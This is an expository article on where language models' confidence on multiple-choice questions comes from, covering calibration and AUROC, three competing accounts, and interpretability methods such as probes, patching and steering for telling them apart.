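# Mechanisms behind language model confidence on multiple-choice questions

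## What confidence on a multiple-choice question is, and three accounts of its source

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions, partly because the model only has to produce one symbol, such as A, B, C or D, which a script can mark. Before producing the symbol, the network computes a score for every symbol it could produce. Researchers usually call the model confident in A when A scores far above the other letters, and unsure when A and B score nearly the same.

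It is an open question whether the model's confidence consists only of that gap. A person who picks A may also feel that she knows the answer or that she is guessing, and this feeling need not match how strongly A appealed to her. A network might similarly have an internal state, separate from the letter scores, that tracks whether it has the answer. This matters in practice to a developer who wants a model to decline the questions it would get wrong, because the developer might read that state if it exists and the letter scores if it doesn't.

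### From a question to a letter

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. This stack is usually described as a residual stream, in which each token position has one running vector and every layer adds its output to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) adopts this description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues.

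Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add to the stream. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward part works only on the vector at its own position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the stream after a layer as the sum of the stream before it, the attention output and the feed-forward output. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

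A token can't attend to later tokens, so one in the middle of the question has no access to the options that follow. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out, only the last position has access to the entire input. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model produces the answer letter from the vector at this position, the last pre-answer token, which is often the colon after the word "Answer".

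After the final layer, the model normalises that vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) states that a token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product of the final vector and that token's column. A high logit for "A" means that the vector has a large component in the direction of A's column. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

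The logit difference between A and B depends only on the final vector's product with the difference between the two letters' columns. Four letters have three independent differences, so their relative strength depends on just three numbers, computed from a vector of thousands. The vector's remaining directions have no effect on the letters' relative strength, but they may contain a good deal of information about whether the model knows the answer, or none.

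### A worked example

Suppose a question asks which metal is liquid at room temperature and offers (A) mercury, (B) gallium, (C) lead and (D) tin. Suppose also that the letters get logits of 3.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The model's softmax covers the whole vocabulary, but a researcher who wants letter confidence keeps only the option letters and shares the probability out among them:

p(A) = exp(3.0) / (exp(3.0) + exp(1.5) + exp(0.5) + exp(0)) ≈ 20.1 / 27.2 ≈ 0.74

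Letter confidence is this probability for the letter that the model chose. (In practice there is some bookkeeping. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, numbered their options 1 to 4 and also counted versions of each numeral with a space in front, which are separate tokens.)

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
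| Logit | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Probability | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.17 |
| Probability at temperature 4.1 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.94 |
| Probability after adding 10 to every logit | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.17 |

The logit difference between A and B is 1.5, which makes A about 4.5 times as probable as B, regardless of the probabilities of C and D. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across all four letters, from zero bits when one letter has all of it to two bits when the four are equal. These quantities usually move together, but they aren't interchangeable. If a model splits nearly all its probability evenly between two options, the logit difference between them is near zero, but the entropy is only about one bit.

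The third row divides every logit by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. The temperature here is 4.1, which Kumaran and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and it halves the confidence in mercury. The letters keep the same ranking, so the model's answer doesn't change.

In the last row, adding 10 to all four logits multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so letter confidence does not change. Letter confidence depends only on how the options compare, so it can be the same whether all four have strong support or none has any. The probabilities from a softmax over the whole vocabulary would change, because the four letters would gain on every other token, but that gain might only mean that the prompt clearly calls for a letter.

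### Judging whether a confidence score is any good

Calibration is one of two ways a confidence score can be good. It means that the score agrees with the actual rate of correct answers, so a model should get about 70% of the questions it answers with confidence 0.7 right. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the questions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of questions in its bin. For example, a bin of 100 questions with an average confidence of 0.74 and 60 correct answers has a gap of 0.14.

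AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the confidence scores are ordered, not on their values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, makes the same distinction between calibration and what psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity.

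A model that reports 0.6 confidence on every question and gets 60% of them right has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which answers are wrong. AUROC is therefore usually the better measure of whether a network registers when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Temperature scaling improves calibration after the fact. The researcher picks the single temperature that gives the lowest ECE on a separate set of questions. The same temperature applies to every question, so the procedure adds no knowledge about any particular one. Kumaran and colleagues describe AUROC as invariant to temperature scaling. This is exactly right with two options, because confidence then depends on a single logit difference, and dividing all the differences by a temperature of 4.1 doesn't change their order.

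With four options, changing the temperature can change which of two questions has the higher confidence. Suppose one question has logits 10, 9.9, 0 and 0, and another has 1.5, 0, 0 and 0. At temperature 1, their top letters have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.60, so the second question has the higher confidence. At temperature 4.1, the probabilities are 0.47 and 0.32, so the first does. The effect may well be small over a large set of questions, but the AUROC for four-option letter confidence does depend a little on the temperature used.

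Verbal confidence is a separate measurement, in which the researcher asks the model how sure it is and the model replies in words or numbers. In the version that Kumaran and colleagues used, the prompt contains the question, the options and the model's earlier answer, and the model picks one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The method is popular largely because it works on commercial systems that don't reveal their logits.

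Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. The replies still ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88. But a stated number is itself a next-token prediction, and a bias toward round numbers seems to partly shape it. When verbal confidence and letter confidence disagree, the cause could therefore be a second internal state, but it could also be this bias.

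### Early evidence that models can judge their own answers

The first results on calibration were discouraging. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that question-answering models such as T5 often answered well, but the probabilities they gave to candidate answers poorly matched how often those answers were correct. The models needed extra training to be better calibrated.

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported a different result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, and the largest produced well-calibrated letter probabilities across a wide range of multiple-choice tests. The model had to see the options and answer with a label; otherwise, its probability would be split among paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Calibration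 generally improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples. Further training on human feedback appeared to wreck calibration, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely restored it on three evaluations.

Kadavath and colleagues noted that a model can be calibrated in this format just by weighing the concrete options against one another, so they did not take this as proof that the models knew what they knew. To test this, they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which requires the model to judge whether any of the other options is right in its own terms. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, including when the prompt contained examples. We would expect these results if letter scores reflect only a comparison between options. However, a bias against the phrase "none of the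 above" would have produced much the same results, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The same researchers then tried two more direct questions. In the first, the model answers an open question and is then shown its answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability of "(A)" is P(True), the model's probability that its answer is correct. With examples in the prompt, answers that scored above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than answers in general. Without examples, the scores clustered near 0.5 and calibration was poor. P(True) is still a letter confidence, since the model chooses between A and B, but the question is now whether a given answer is right instead of which option is right.

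P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the network to make this prediction. They sampled 30 of the model's answers to each question in a trivia set and trained the new output on how many were correct. The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia questions not seen in training. The same trivia-trained predictor scored 0.93 on arithmetic problems, 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on completing stories, and its calibration outside trivia was often bad.

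P(IK) falls short of direct evidence for an internal state of knowing, though people sometimes cite it that way. First, the training adjusted the entire model along with the new output, so the result shows that a network can learn to predict its own success, but not whether the signal was there before training. Second, the predictor might have learnt which questions are hard for everybody. Kadavath and colleagues raised this second concern and compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, a modest effect that points to some self-knowledge.

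### Three accounts

The possible answers to the opening question fall into three groups. Their names here are labels of convenience and don't come from the literature.

On the letter-strength account, confidence is nothing more than the relative strength of the option letters. If a model says it is 90% sure, or declines to answer, that response comes from the gap in strength between the letters, perhaps with some distortion.

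On the knowing-state account, a separate internal state tracks whether the model knows the answer. The model could then strongly favour one letter, say the one for gallium, while a low value of this state indicates that the model has no real basis for the choice. The state could also be high, indicating that the model has the relevant facts, when two letters are nearly tied.

The shared-source account is a middle position in which one earlier representation feeds both the answer letters and the model's self-assessment. The two would often agree because they share a source, but would differ where they draw on different parts of that representation or add their own noise.

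Few researchers defend any of these three accounts in a pure form. In the abstention study that the temperature of 4.1 came from, Kumaran and colleagues propose something close to a shared source, an internal representation with one component tied to producing the answer and another tied to evaluating it. Inconsistent terminology also makes the accounts harder to tell apart. Much of this work is called research on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, but Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition of the term for language models. Some authors use it to mean assessing competence from internal representations, while others use it to mean little more than revising a draft.

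Cognitive science has a more precise version of this dispute. One tradition, which the review *Metacognition* traces through signal detection theory, equates confidence with the evidence for one choice over another. Statistical decision confidence is a later, more formal idea related to it. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) call this first-order confidence and include it in a more general mathematical framework.

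Their standard case is a person judging whether a pattern of dots is moving left (−1) or right (+1). The person receives a noisy internal sample, called the decision variable, and answers "right" if it is above zero. In the first-order model, the same sample also determines the person's confidence. Suppose the dots are moving left, but noise produces a sample of +0.05. The person incorrectly answers "right", and if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, their confidence is about 0.52.

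The parallel with option letters is exact for two options. In the dots model, confidence is a logistic function of the decision variable, and a two-letter softmax is the same function of the logit difference. The letter-strength account therefore describes first-order confidence in the strict sense, and it shares the main limitation of first-order models. Because the same quantity determines both the choice and the confidence, confidence in a choice between two options can never fall below 0.5. A first-order model therefore cannot detect errors in its own choices, since Fleming and Daw define error detection as a belief that the alternative was more likely to be right.

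If the model outputs its top-scoring letter, that letter always has the highest letter confidence, which is at least 0.25 when there are four letters. Low letter confidence can still indicate that an answer is probably wrong, but letter confidence cannot flag an error when the wrong letter scored far above the others.

A second-order system avoids this because its confidence depends on a separate variable. Fleming and Daw explain it with two people who watch the same dots, each with their own noise. One makes a choice, and the other sees that choice and uses her own view of the dots to estimate whether it was right. They propose that a single mind can judge its own choices in the same way.

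In the second-order model, error detection works best when the confidence variable is precise, and it weakens as the correlation between that variable and the decision variable approaches 1. If the two variables are also equally noisy, the model reduces to the first-order one. Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate, postdecisional model, which can detect errors too because confidence uses the decision variable plus evidence that arrives after the choice.

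*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between first-order and second-order accounts of confidence to language models. On a first-order account, verbal confidence is a readout of the probabilities that produced the answer tokens. On a second-order account, it is a further evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, based on partly independent signals.

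The knowing-state account is second-order in this sense, but a state like P(IK) exists before there is any answer, so it concerns the question and not the decision. It could indicate that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, but it would need to be combined with the chosen letter to give a confidence in that letter. The shared-source account can be closer to first-order or second-order, depending on how the letters and the self-assessment are computed from the common representation. If both are computed in the same way, the account amounts to first-order confidence, and the more the computations differ, the closer it comes to second-order.

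Asking for verbal confidence in a separate run that includes the model's own answer also doesn't settle which account is correct, even though this setup looks second-order from outside. The network may simply redo the comparison between the answer letters and report the result, or it may extract information on the second reading that it didn't extract on the first, as in the postdecisional model.

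Even in people, outward behaviour is weak evidence for which account of confidence is right. Confidence typically rises with the strength of the stimulus when the answer is correct and falls with it when the answer is wrong. Fleming and Daw showed in simulations that all three of their models produce this pattern, so it does not by itself show self-monitoring. In the first-order model, confidence depends on the size of the decision variable in the same way for right and wrong answers, whereas in the other two the relation between confidence and its internal variable differs between right and wrong answers. Experimenters cannot observe these variables directly on a single trial in people, but in a language model with open weights they can read the logit difference for every question, along with the vector that produced it.

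## Methods for telling the accounts apart

A researcher with open weights can measure what the vector at the last token before the answer contains, or change that vector and see how the model's output changes. The logit lens, direct logit attribution and linear probes are measurements, while patching, ablation and steering are interventions. Sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs start as measurements, which researchers then check by intervening. A measurement can find what looks like a separate state of knowing, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

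### Letter scores before the final layer

The logit lens applies the model's output step early, to the vector h at the last position after some intermediate layer:

scores = W · LN(h)

W is the unembedding matrix and LN is layer normalisation, which centres the vector and divides it by its standard deviation. Repeating this calculation at every layer gives each letter a score per layer and shows where the letters separate. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) applies the lens to Llama, Olmo and Qwen models and plots both logits and probabilities. The effect of a component that pushes a letter down can be visible in the logits but not in the probabilities, because average and suppressed tokens are both close to zero after the softmax. Probabilities show whether a letter has become more likely than the rest of the vocabulary.

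The lens can't detect a state of knowing that lies outside the token directions. It can show roughly when the letters separate, and a confidence signal that appears well before then would be weak evidence against the letter-strength account. The evidence would be weak because Wiegreffe's team found that the information that decides the letter can be present a few layers before the lens shows it.

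Direct logit attribution splits the final gap between two letters into contributions from parts of the network. The final vector is a sum of outputs, so the logit difference is also a sum:

logit(A) − logit(B) = Σ (a − b) · c / s

Here a and b are the unembedding columns for the two letters, c runs over the centred outputs of the attention heads and feed-forward layers (plus the initial embedding), and s is the number that the final normalisation divides by.

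The method treats s as a constant, so it can miss a mechanism that matters for confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward layer of several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. These neurons write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so their direct attribution is tiny. However, they make the vector longer, which raises s and shrinks all the logits. The researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, both with s free to vary and with s held constant. The two results were about the same for randomly selected neurons, but for some entropy neurons the effect with s held constant was only a small fraction of the effect when s could vary.

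In the earlier question about mercury, doubling s would act like a temperature of 2 and lower letter confidence in A from 0.74 to 0.50. This fits the letter-strength account, because the neurons work by changing letter strength. But a separate state of knowing could also influence the letters through such neurons, and direct attribution would not detect that influence.

### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, a researcher records activations on many questions and fits a prediction of the form

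ŷ = w · h + b

where y might be stated confidence or whether the answer was correct. Kumaran and colleagues, in their work on verbal confidence, used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and tested each probe on questions left out of its training. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in y that the predictions account for.

A probe that predicts letter confidence from a late layer proves very little. Apart from the normalisation, the logit difference is already a linear function of the late residual stream, so all three accounts predict that the probe will succeed. Success at predicting stated confidence isn't much better, since stated confidence usually correlates with letter confidence. The useful quantity is what the activations add once the letters have had their say:

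incremental R² = R²(letters and activations) − R²(letters alone)

If letter measures alone give an R² of 0.10 and adding activations raises it to 0.40, the increment is 0.30. The letter-strength account predicts an increment near zero, provided the letter measures are good enough.

That proviso is hard to meet. Suppose a model states the same low confidence whenever letter confidence is below 0.6, and higher values above that. A straight-line fit on letter confidence would not capture this pattern, so the activations could seem to add information that letter confidence already contains. Kumaran and colleagues worked mainly with free-text answers and used six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities, including their mean, minimum and variance. This baseline is broader than a single number, but all six summaries entered the regression linearly. A fair baseline for a multiple-choice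 question would include all the letter logits and the entropy, and would allow curved relationships.

If the model states its confidence in a second run, it may recompute the letter comparison when it processes the question again and get a slightly different result. Activations from the second run could then predict stated confidence better than the first run's letter logits do, even if stated confidence depends only on letter strength. The researcher can check for this by asking for the letter again in the second context and adding those logits to the baseline.

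A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Kumaran and colleagues decoded verbal confidence at token positions where steering had no effect on it.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran a model on a question whose correct option was A, then reordered the options so that the correct one was B and ran it again, saving the final-position vector after each layer. They then reran the first prompt once for each layer, replacing that layer's final-position vector with the saved one and recording the letter scores. If the model switches from A to B, the saved vector contains the information that decides the letter. The method requires the model to answer both versions correctly.

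Patching often has a partial effect, especially when the researcher first damages the input and then tries to restore the original behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues measure this as

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If corrupting the answer tokens lowers stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.05, and patching one vector raises it to 0.25, the patch has recovered 0.20 of the lost 0.80, or 25%.

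A patch copies everything in the vector, including the topic, the preferred letter and any information about whether the model knows the answer. To isolate confidence, Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations between questions with high and low stated confidence. For each high-confidence recipient, they compared the effect of a low-confidence donor with that of another high-confidence donor. Both swaps bring in content from another question, so a systematic difference between them should come from the donor's confidence. They also matched donors and recipients on question and answer length. A multiple-choice version that tests the letter-strength account would also have to match donors on their letter logits, because otherwise the swap might just transfer a stronger preference for a letter.

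Ablation removes information instead of importing it. The researcher can replace a whole activation with its average over many questions, or remove only its component along a unit direction v:

h_new = h − (h · v)v

An average activation doesn't represent average confidence. Kumaran and colleagues compare it to averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible", which doesn't produce "mediocre". So although ablation tests whether the model needs some piece of information, a rise or fall in stated confidence afterwards has no simple interpretation. Attention blocking, a related method, sets the attention from one token position to another to zero to test whether the model needs information to pass directly between them.

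An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret because networks often have backups. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the attention heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to change how it completed a sentence. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate for the intervention. A state of knowing could have similar backups, so removing one copy might not change the model's behavior.

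### Steering vectors

A steering vector is usually the difference between the average activations of two groups of questions, here with high and low confidence. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the residual stream:

v = mean(h on high-confidence questions) − mean(h on low-confidence questions)

h_new = h + αv

The choice of groups to contrast matters. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the top and bottom quarters of activations from a prompt in which the model only states its confidence and doesn't solve the problem. Adding the resulting vector raised stated confidence roughly in proportion to α, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The vector can therefore control the report, but it might do so by changing the model's choice of number rather than a judgement about the answer.

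If the two groups of questions used to build a steering vector differ in letter confidence, the vector may simply change how strongly the model favours the letters. In their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues sorted questions by the model's confidence in its best option minus its confidence in "5", the symbol for abstaining. They balanced the groups so that no option numeral made up more than 28% of either. This stops the vector from favouring a single option, such as 2, but it can still favour all four options over "5", because the sorting selected for that difference. The letter-strength account would therefore also predict a fall in abstention after steering.

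Their mediation analysis tries to work out how the steering has its effect. It divides the total effect c into three parts:

c = c′ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The first product, a₁b₁, is the effect that passes through a shift in confidence from "5" to the real options. The second is the effect that passes through a change in the rule linking confidence to abstention, and c′ is the remaining effect. With a yes-or-no outcome, these parts only approximately add up to the total effect. The method has a weakness, because the model abstains exactly when "5" scores higher than every real option. The first pathway therefore almost measures the outcome itself, and a₁b₁ should be large whatever made the scores change.

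#### A toy example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, there are only two letters, and A's output column minus B's is (1, 0). If the vector before the output is (1.5, 0), the logit difference is 1.5. Adding (0, 2) gives (1.5, 2), and the logit difference is still

1.5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1.5

If the model now states a different confidence, the change must have come through something other than a direct effect on the letter logits. Adding (2, 0) instead would raise the logit difference to 3.5, so a change in stated confidence might only reflect that larger difference.

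However, the addition may still affect the letter logits indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the researcher adds (0, 2) in a middle layer, and a later layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first. The final vector is then (2.5, 2), so the logit difference rises to 2.5 and letter confidence rises from 0.82 to 0.92.

The final normalisation can also change the letter logits, even when the steering vector is at right angles to the letter directions. For example, adding (0, 2) to (1.5, 0) increases the vector's length from 1.5 to 2.5. If normalisation scales it back to 1.5, the first coordinate shrinks to 0.9 and letter confidence falls to 0.71. Researchers therefore have to measure the letter logits again after steering.

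#### What a working vector can show

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a successful steering vector doesn't identify the direction the model uses. Adding αv to an activation changes the logits by about αJv when α is small, where the Jacobian J gives each logit's sensitivity to each coordinate of the activation. If Ju = 0 for some nonzero vector u, then v + u steers the logits just as well as v. Infinitely many vectors would then have the same effect, and behaviour alone couldn't show which one the model uses.

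Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They steered a Llama and a Qwen model towards traits such as formality and politeness, then added random perpendicular directions to the steering vectors. Average effect sizes were about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, below their cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible effect. But we would expect most random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions to do little. They also found two sentiment vectors for Llama that gave similar results despite pointing in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54). This could also happen if neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

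To a first approximation, a vector of 4,096 numbers can change in at least 4,093 independent directions without affecting the three independent differences between the answer letters' scores. The knowing-state account is correct only if a change in at least one of these directions affects the model's self-assessment.

Inverting the question is a simpler control that also helps. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes steering Qwen3 on 400 partial solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and asking the model whether the answer was likely to be correct. Positive steering made "yes" more common. When the researchers inverted the question, the same steering made "yes" less common, so the vector wasn't just making the word more likely.

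Researchers also need to account for initial confidence when measuring the effect of steering, because an answer that starts near the top of the scale has little room to rise. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a 0–9 scale and splits answers into ten groups by initial confidence. Steering downward with its confidence vector lowered ratings by more than 2 points in almost every group, but from the sixth group on, the top of the scale limited how far upward steering could raise them. A single average across all groups would have understated the upward effect.

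### Sparse features and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which introduces a software library for this kind of analysis, give the two steps as

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step computes the feature activations z, using f to keep them from going negative, and the second uses them to reconstruct h. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few active features. There are often at least 32 times as many features as numbers in h. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most.

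To look for an internal state that tracks whether the model knows the answer, a researcher could search for features that predict errors after accounting for the letter logits, then suppress those features and measure the effect. A feature's name is weak evidence by itself, because an "uncertainty" feature might respond to cautious writing in general, whether or not the model knows the answer. Suppressing a feature also steers the model along that feature's column of the decoder matrix W_dec, so it can shift the letter logits in the same way as any other steering vector.

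Attribution graphs connect features across layers. They typically use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. For a given prompt, the researcher freezes the attention patterns and normalisation scales, which makes the remaining connections between features linear. The researcher can then calculate each feature's direct effect on later features and on the output, remove the weakest connections, and test the remaining graph by changing features in the real model.

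The circuit-tracer library can build a graph for the difference between two logits. A researcher could therefore build one graph for A minus B and another for the model's stated confidence, and look for features that appear in both. If the shared-source account is correct, the two graphs should begin with the same features and diverge before they reach the answer letters.

These graphs are incomplete. The transcoders don't reproduce the feed-forward layers perfectly, so some of the effect comes from "error nodes" with no interpretation. Freezing the normalisation scale also removes the route through which entropy neurons act. With attention frozen, a graph can show that information moved from option B to the last position but not why the model attended to B, which is often the main question in multiple choice.

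Kamath and colleagues address the attention problem by splitting each attention score into interactions between features. Before the softmax, the score is

q · W_QK k

where q is the vector at the position doing the attending, k is the vector at the position it attends to, and W_QK is a matrix belonging to the attention head. If q and k are each sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus bias and error terms. The researchers used this to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku picks out a correct option. The method explains individual scores better than it explains the competition among positions for attention.

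### What each account predicts

| Method | Letter-strength account | Knowing-state account | Shared-source account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Confidence develops with the letter gap | The state may be invisible to the lens | A common signal may appear before the letter gap |
| Direct logit attribution | Parts that set the letter gap also determine confidence | Some parts affect confidence but add little to the gap | Some early parts affect both indirectly |
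| Linear probe, after accounting for letters | Activations add almost nothing | Activations add information about confidence and correctness | Activations add information where the two outputs differ |
| Patching, with donors matched on letter logits | The donor's confidence doesn't transfer | It transfers | It transfers, and early patches may also move the letters |
| Steering, with letter logits unchanged | Confidence and abstention stay the same | Both can change | Both can change if the push comes after the split |
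| Ablation of the candidate state | Confidence changes only if the letters do | Self-assessment suffers and the letters can stay intact | Early ablation affects both, later ablation may affect one |
| Sparse features | Confidence features add nothing beyond the letters | Some features track knowledge separately | Some features feed both outputs |
| Attribution graphs | Stated confidence depends on the letter comparison | It has a largely separate source | Both outputs branch from a common source |

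The last two accounts make similar predictions in several rows. Under both, self-assessment can change while the answer letters stay fixed, so telling the accounts apart requires finding where in the network an intervention starts to affect both self-assessment and the letters.

### A discriminating experiment

If the letter-strength account is right, changing another internal state while the letter logits stay fixed should not change stated confidence or abstention. An experiment could clearly refute this prediction.

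First, the researcher needs a candidate for the knowing state. One way to find one is to group questions with nearly identical letter logits and train a probe within those groups to predict which answers are correct. Letter confidence then can't explain why the probe's direction, u, predicts correctness. u should also predict correctness on new questions.

Next, the researcher removes any part of u that would move the letters. Let J now contain only the sensitivities of the three letter differences. The adjusted direction is

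d = u − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Ju

In the toy example, this turns (1, 2) into (0, 2). The calculation is exact only for very small pushes, so the researcher still has to run the steered model and discard any case where a letter difference changed by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.05.

The abstention option usually has its own letter or numeral, and that symbol's score is part of the outcome, so the experiment should let it vary while holding fixed the score differences among the real answer options. Because the steering vector might only be promoting that symbol, the researcher can change which symbol means "abstain" and repeat the test. For stated confidence, the equivalent check is to ask both how likely the answer is to be right and how likely it is to be wrong. The researcher should also ask for the answer letter again at that stage, in case steering changed how the model compares the options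 on a second reading.

A reverse experiment would hold the candidate knowing state fixed and widen the gaps between the answer letters' scores. Under the letter-strength account, stated confidence should rise and abstention should fall, while under the pure knowing-state account neither should change. Researchers could also test whether the letter scores and the self-assessment share a source by intervening in earlier layers and letting the letter scores change. Changing a shared source should move both, whereas a later intervention could move them separately.

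*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) contains an experiment close to this design, using Google's Gemma 4 31B. The researchers used activations from just after the answer to build one steering vector for calibrated letter confidence and another for verbal confidence. They split the vectors into shared and orthogonal parts, then added the orthogonal parts at the last token before the answer, where the model chose A to commit to an answer or B to abstain. They compared the results with unsteered runs on the same 200 questions.

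This controls for more than ordinary steering does, but a direction orthogonal to a letter-confidence vector can still affect the letters. The letter-confidence vector is an average difference between groups of questions and may not match the directions that set the letter logits. Later layers could also turn the orthogonal part into letter strength, as in the toy example. A stricter test would be to measure the original option logits after steering and keep only the cases where they didn't change.

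If confidence and abstention changed with the letters held fixed, the strict letter-strength account would be wrong for that model. But the vector might just make the model more cautious, so this result alone wouldn't show that the model has a state of knowing. The candidate state would also have to separate right answers from wrong ones among questions with the same letter confidence, with an AUROC above 0.5. And steering along it would have to change confidence and abstention more than steering along random vectors of the same length that also leave the letters unchanged.

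If pushing along d didn't change stated confidence, the result would be harder to interpret, because the researcher might have chosen the wrong direction or layer, or the network might have a backup mechanism. The most informative comparison is with the original vector u. If a push along u changes stated confidence but a push of similar size along d doesn't, the effect of u probably depended on the letters.

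## How the option letters get their activation

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to find the right option and then the letter that goes with it. Researchers call the second step symbol binding. If the two steps happen at different points in the network, the gap between the letters could result from an earlier comparison between the options, and a self-assessment could use that comparison without relying on the letters. The shared-source account requires something like this, but the letter-strength account doesn't.

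### Correct-letter heads in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), was an early study of this process in a large model. They examined Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, using MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting.

They also tested two smaller versions of the model, scoring each by the letter it preferred and by the option text it preferred. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26% by letter, about chance, and 32% by text, while the full-size model got 68% and 65%. The 7-billion-parameter version therefore seems to have had a little knowledge that its letter choices didn't reflect. On a synthetic test that only asked which option matched a given word, the smaller models' average loss was the same as if they had given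 each letter a probability of 0.25. Low letter confidence in such a model could just mean that it can't do symbol binding.

Each attention layer in Chinchilla has 64 heads that independently move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that position and copies from it. Using direct logit attribution, Lieberum's team found that 32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter. They then replaced the outputs of all 45 components with those from a prompt with a different right answer, which recovered most of the model's performance on that other answer.

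Some of these components are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit. Other heads attend to all four letters about equally, or mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is. Most of the 13 feed-forward layers also contribute strongly to only one or two letters. So even in this early account, a letter's logit comes partly from a general mechanism and partly from components that favour particular letters.

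The information about which option is right has to reach a correct-letter head through its query at the last token. Each letter comes before its option's text, so the vector at "B" contains nothing about what option B says. Lieberum and colleagues traced the information to a few earlier heads, which they named content gatherers, that attend from the last token to the end of the right option's text. The most important one, in layer 24, has a small direct effect on the letters, but patching it has a very large total effect because it directs the attention of the correct-letter heads in later layers. The content gatherers sometimes split their attention between two options, which the researchers read as a possible sign of uncertainty.

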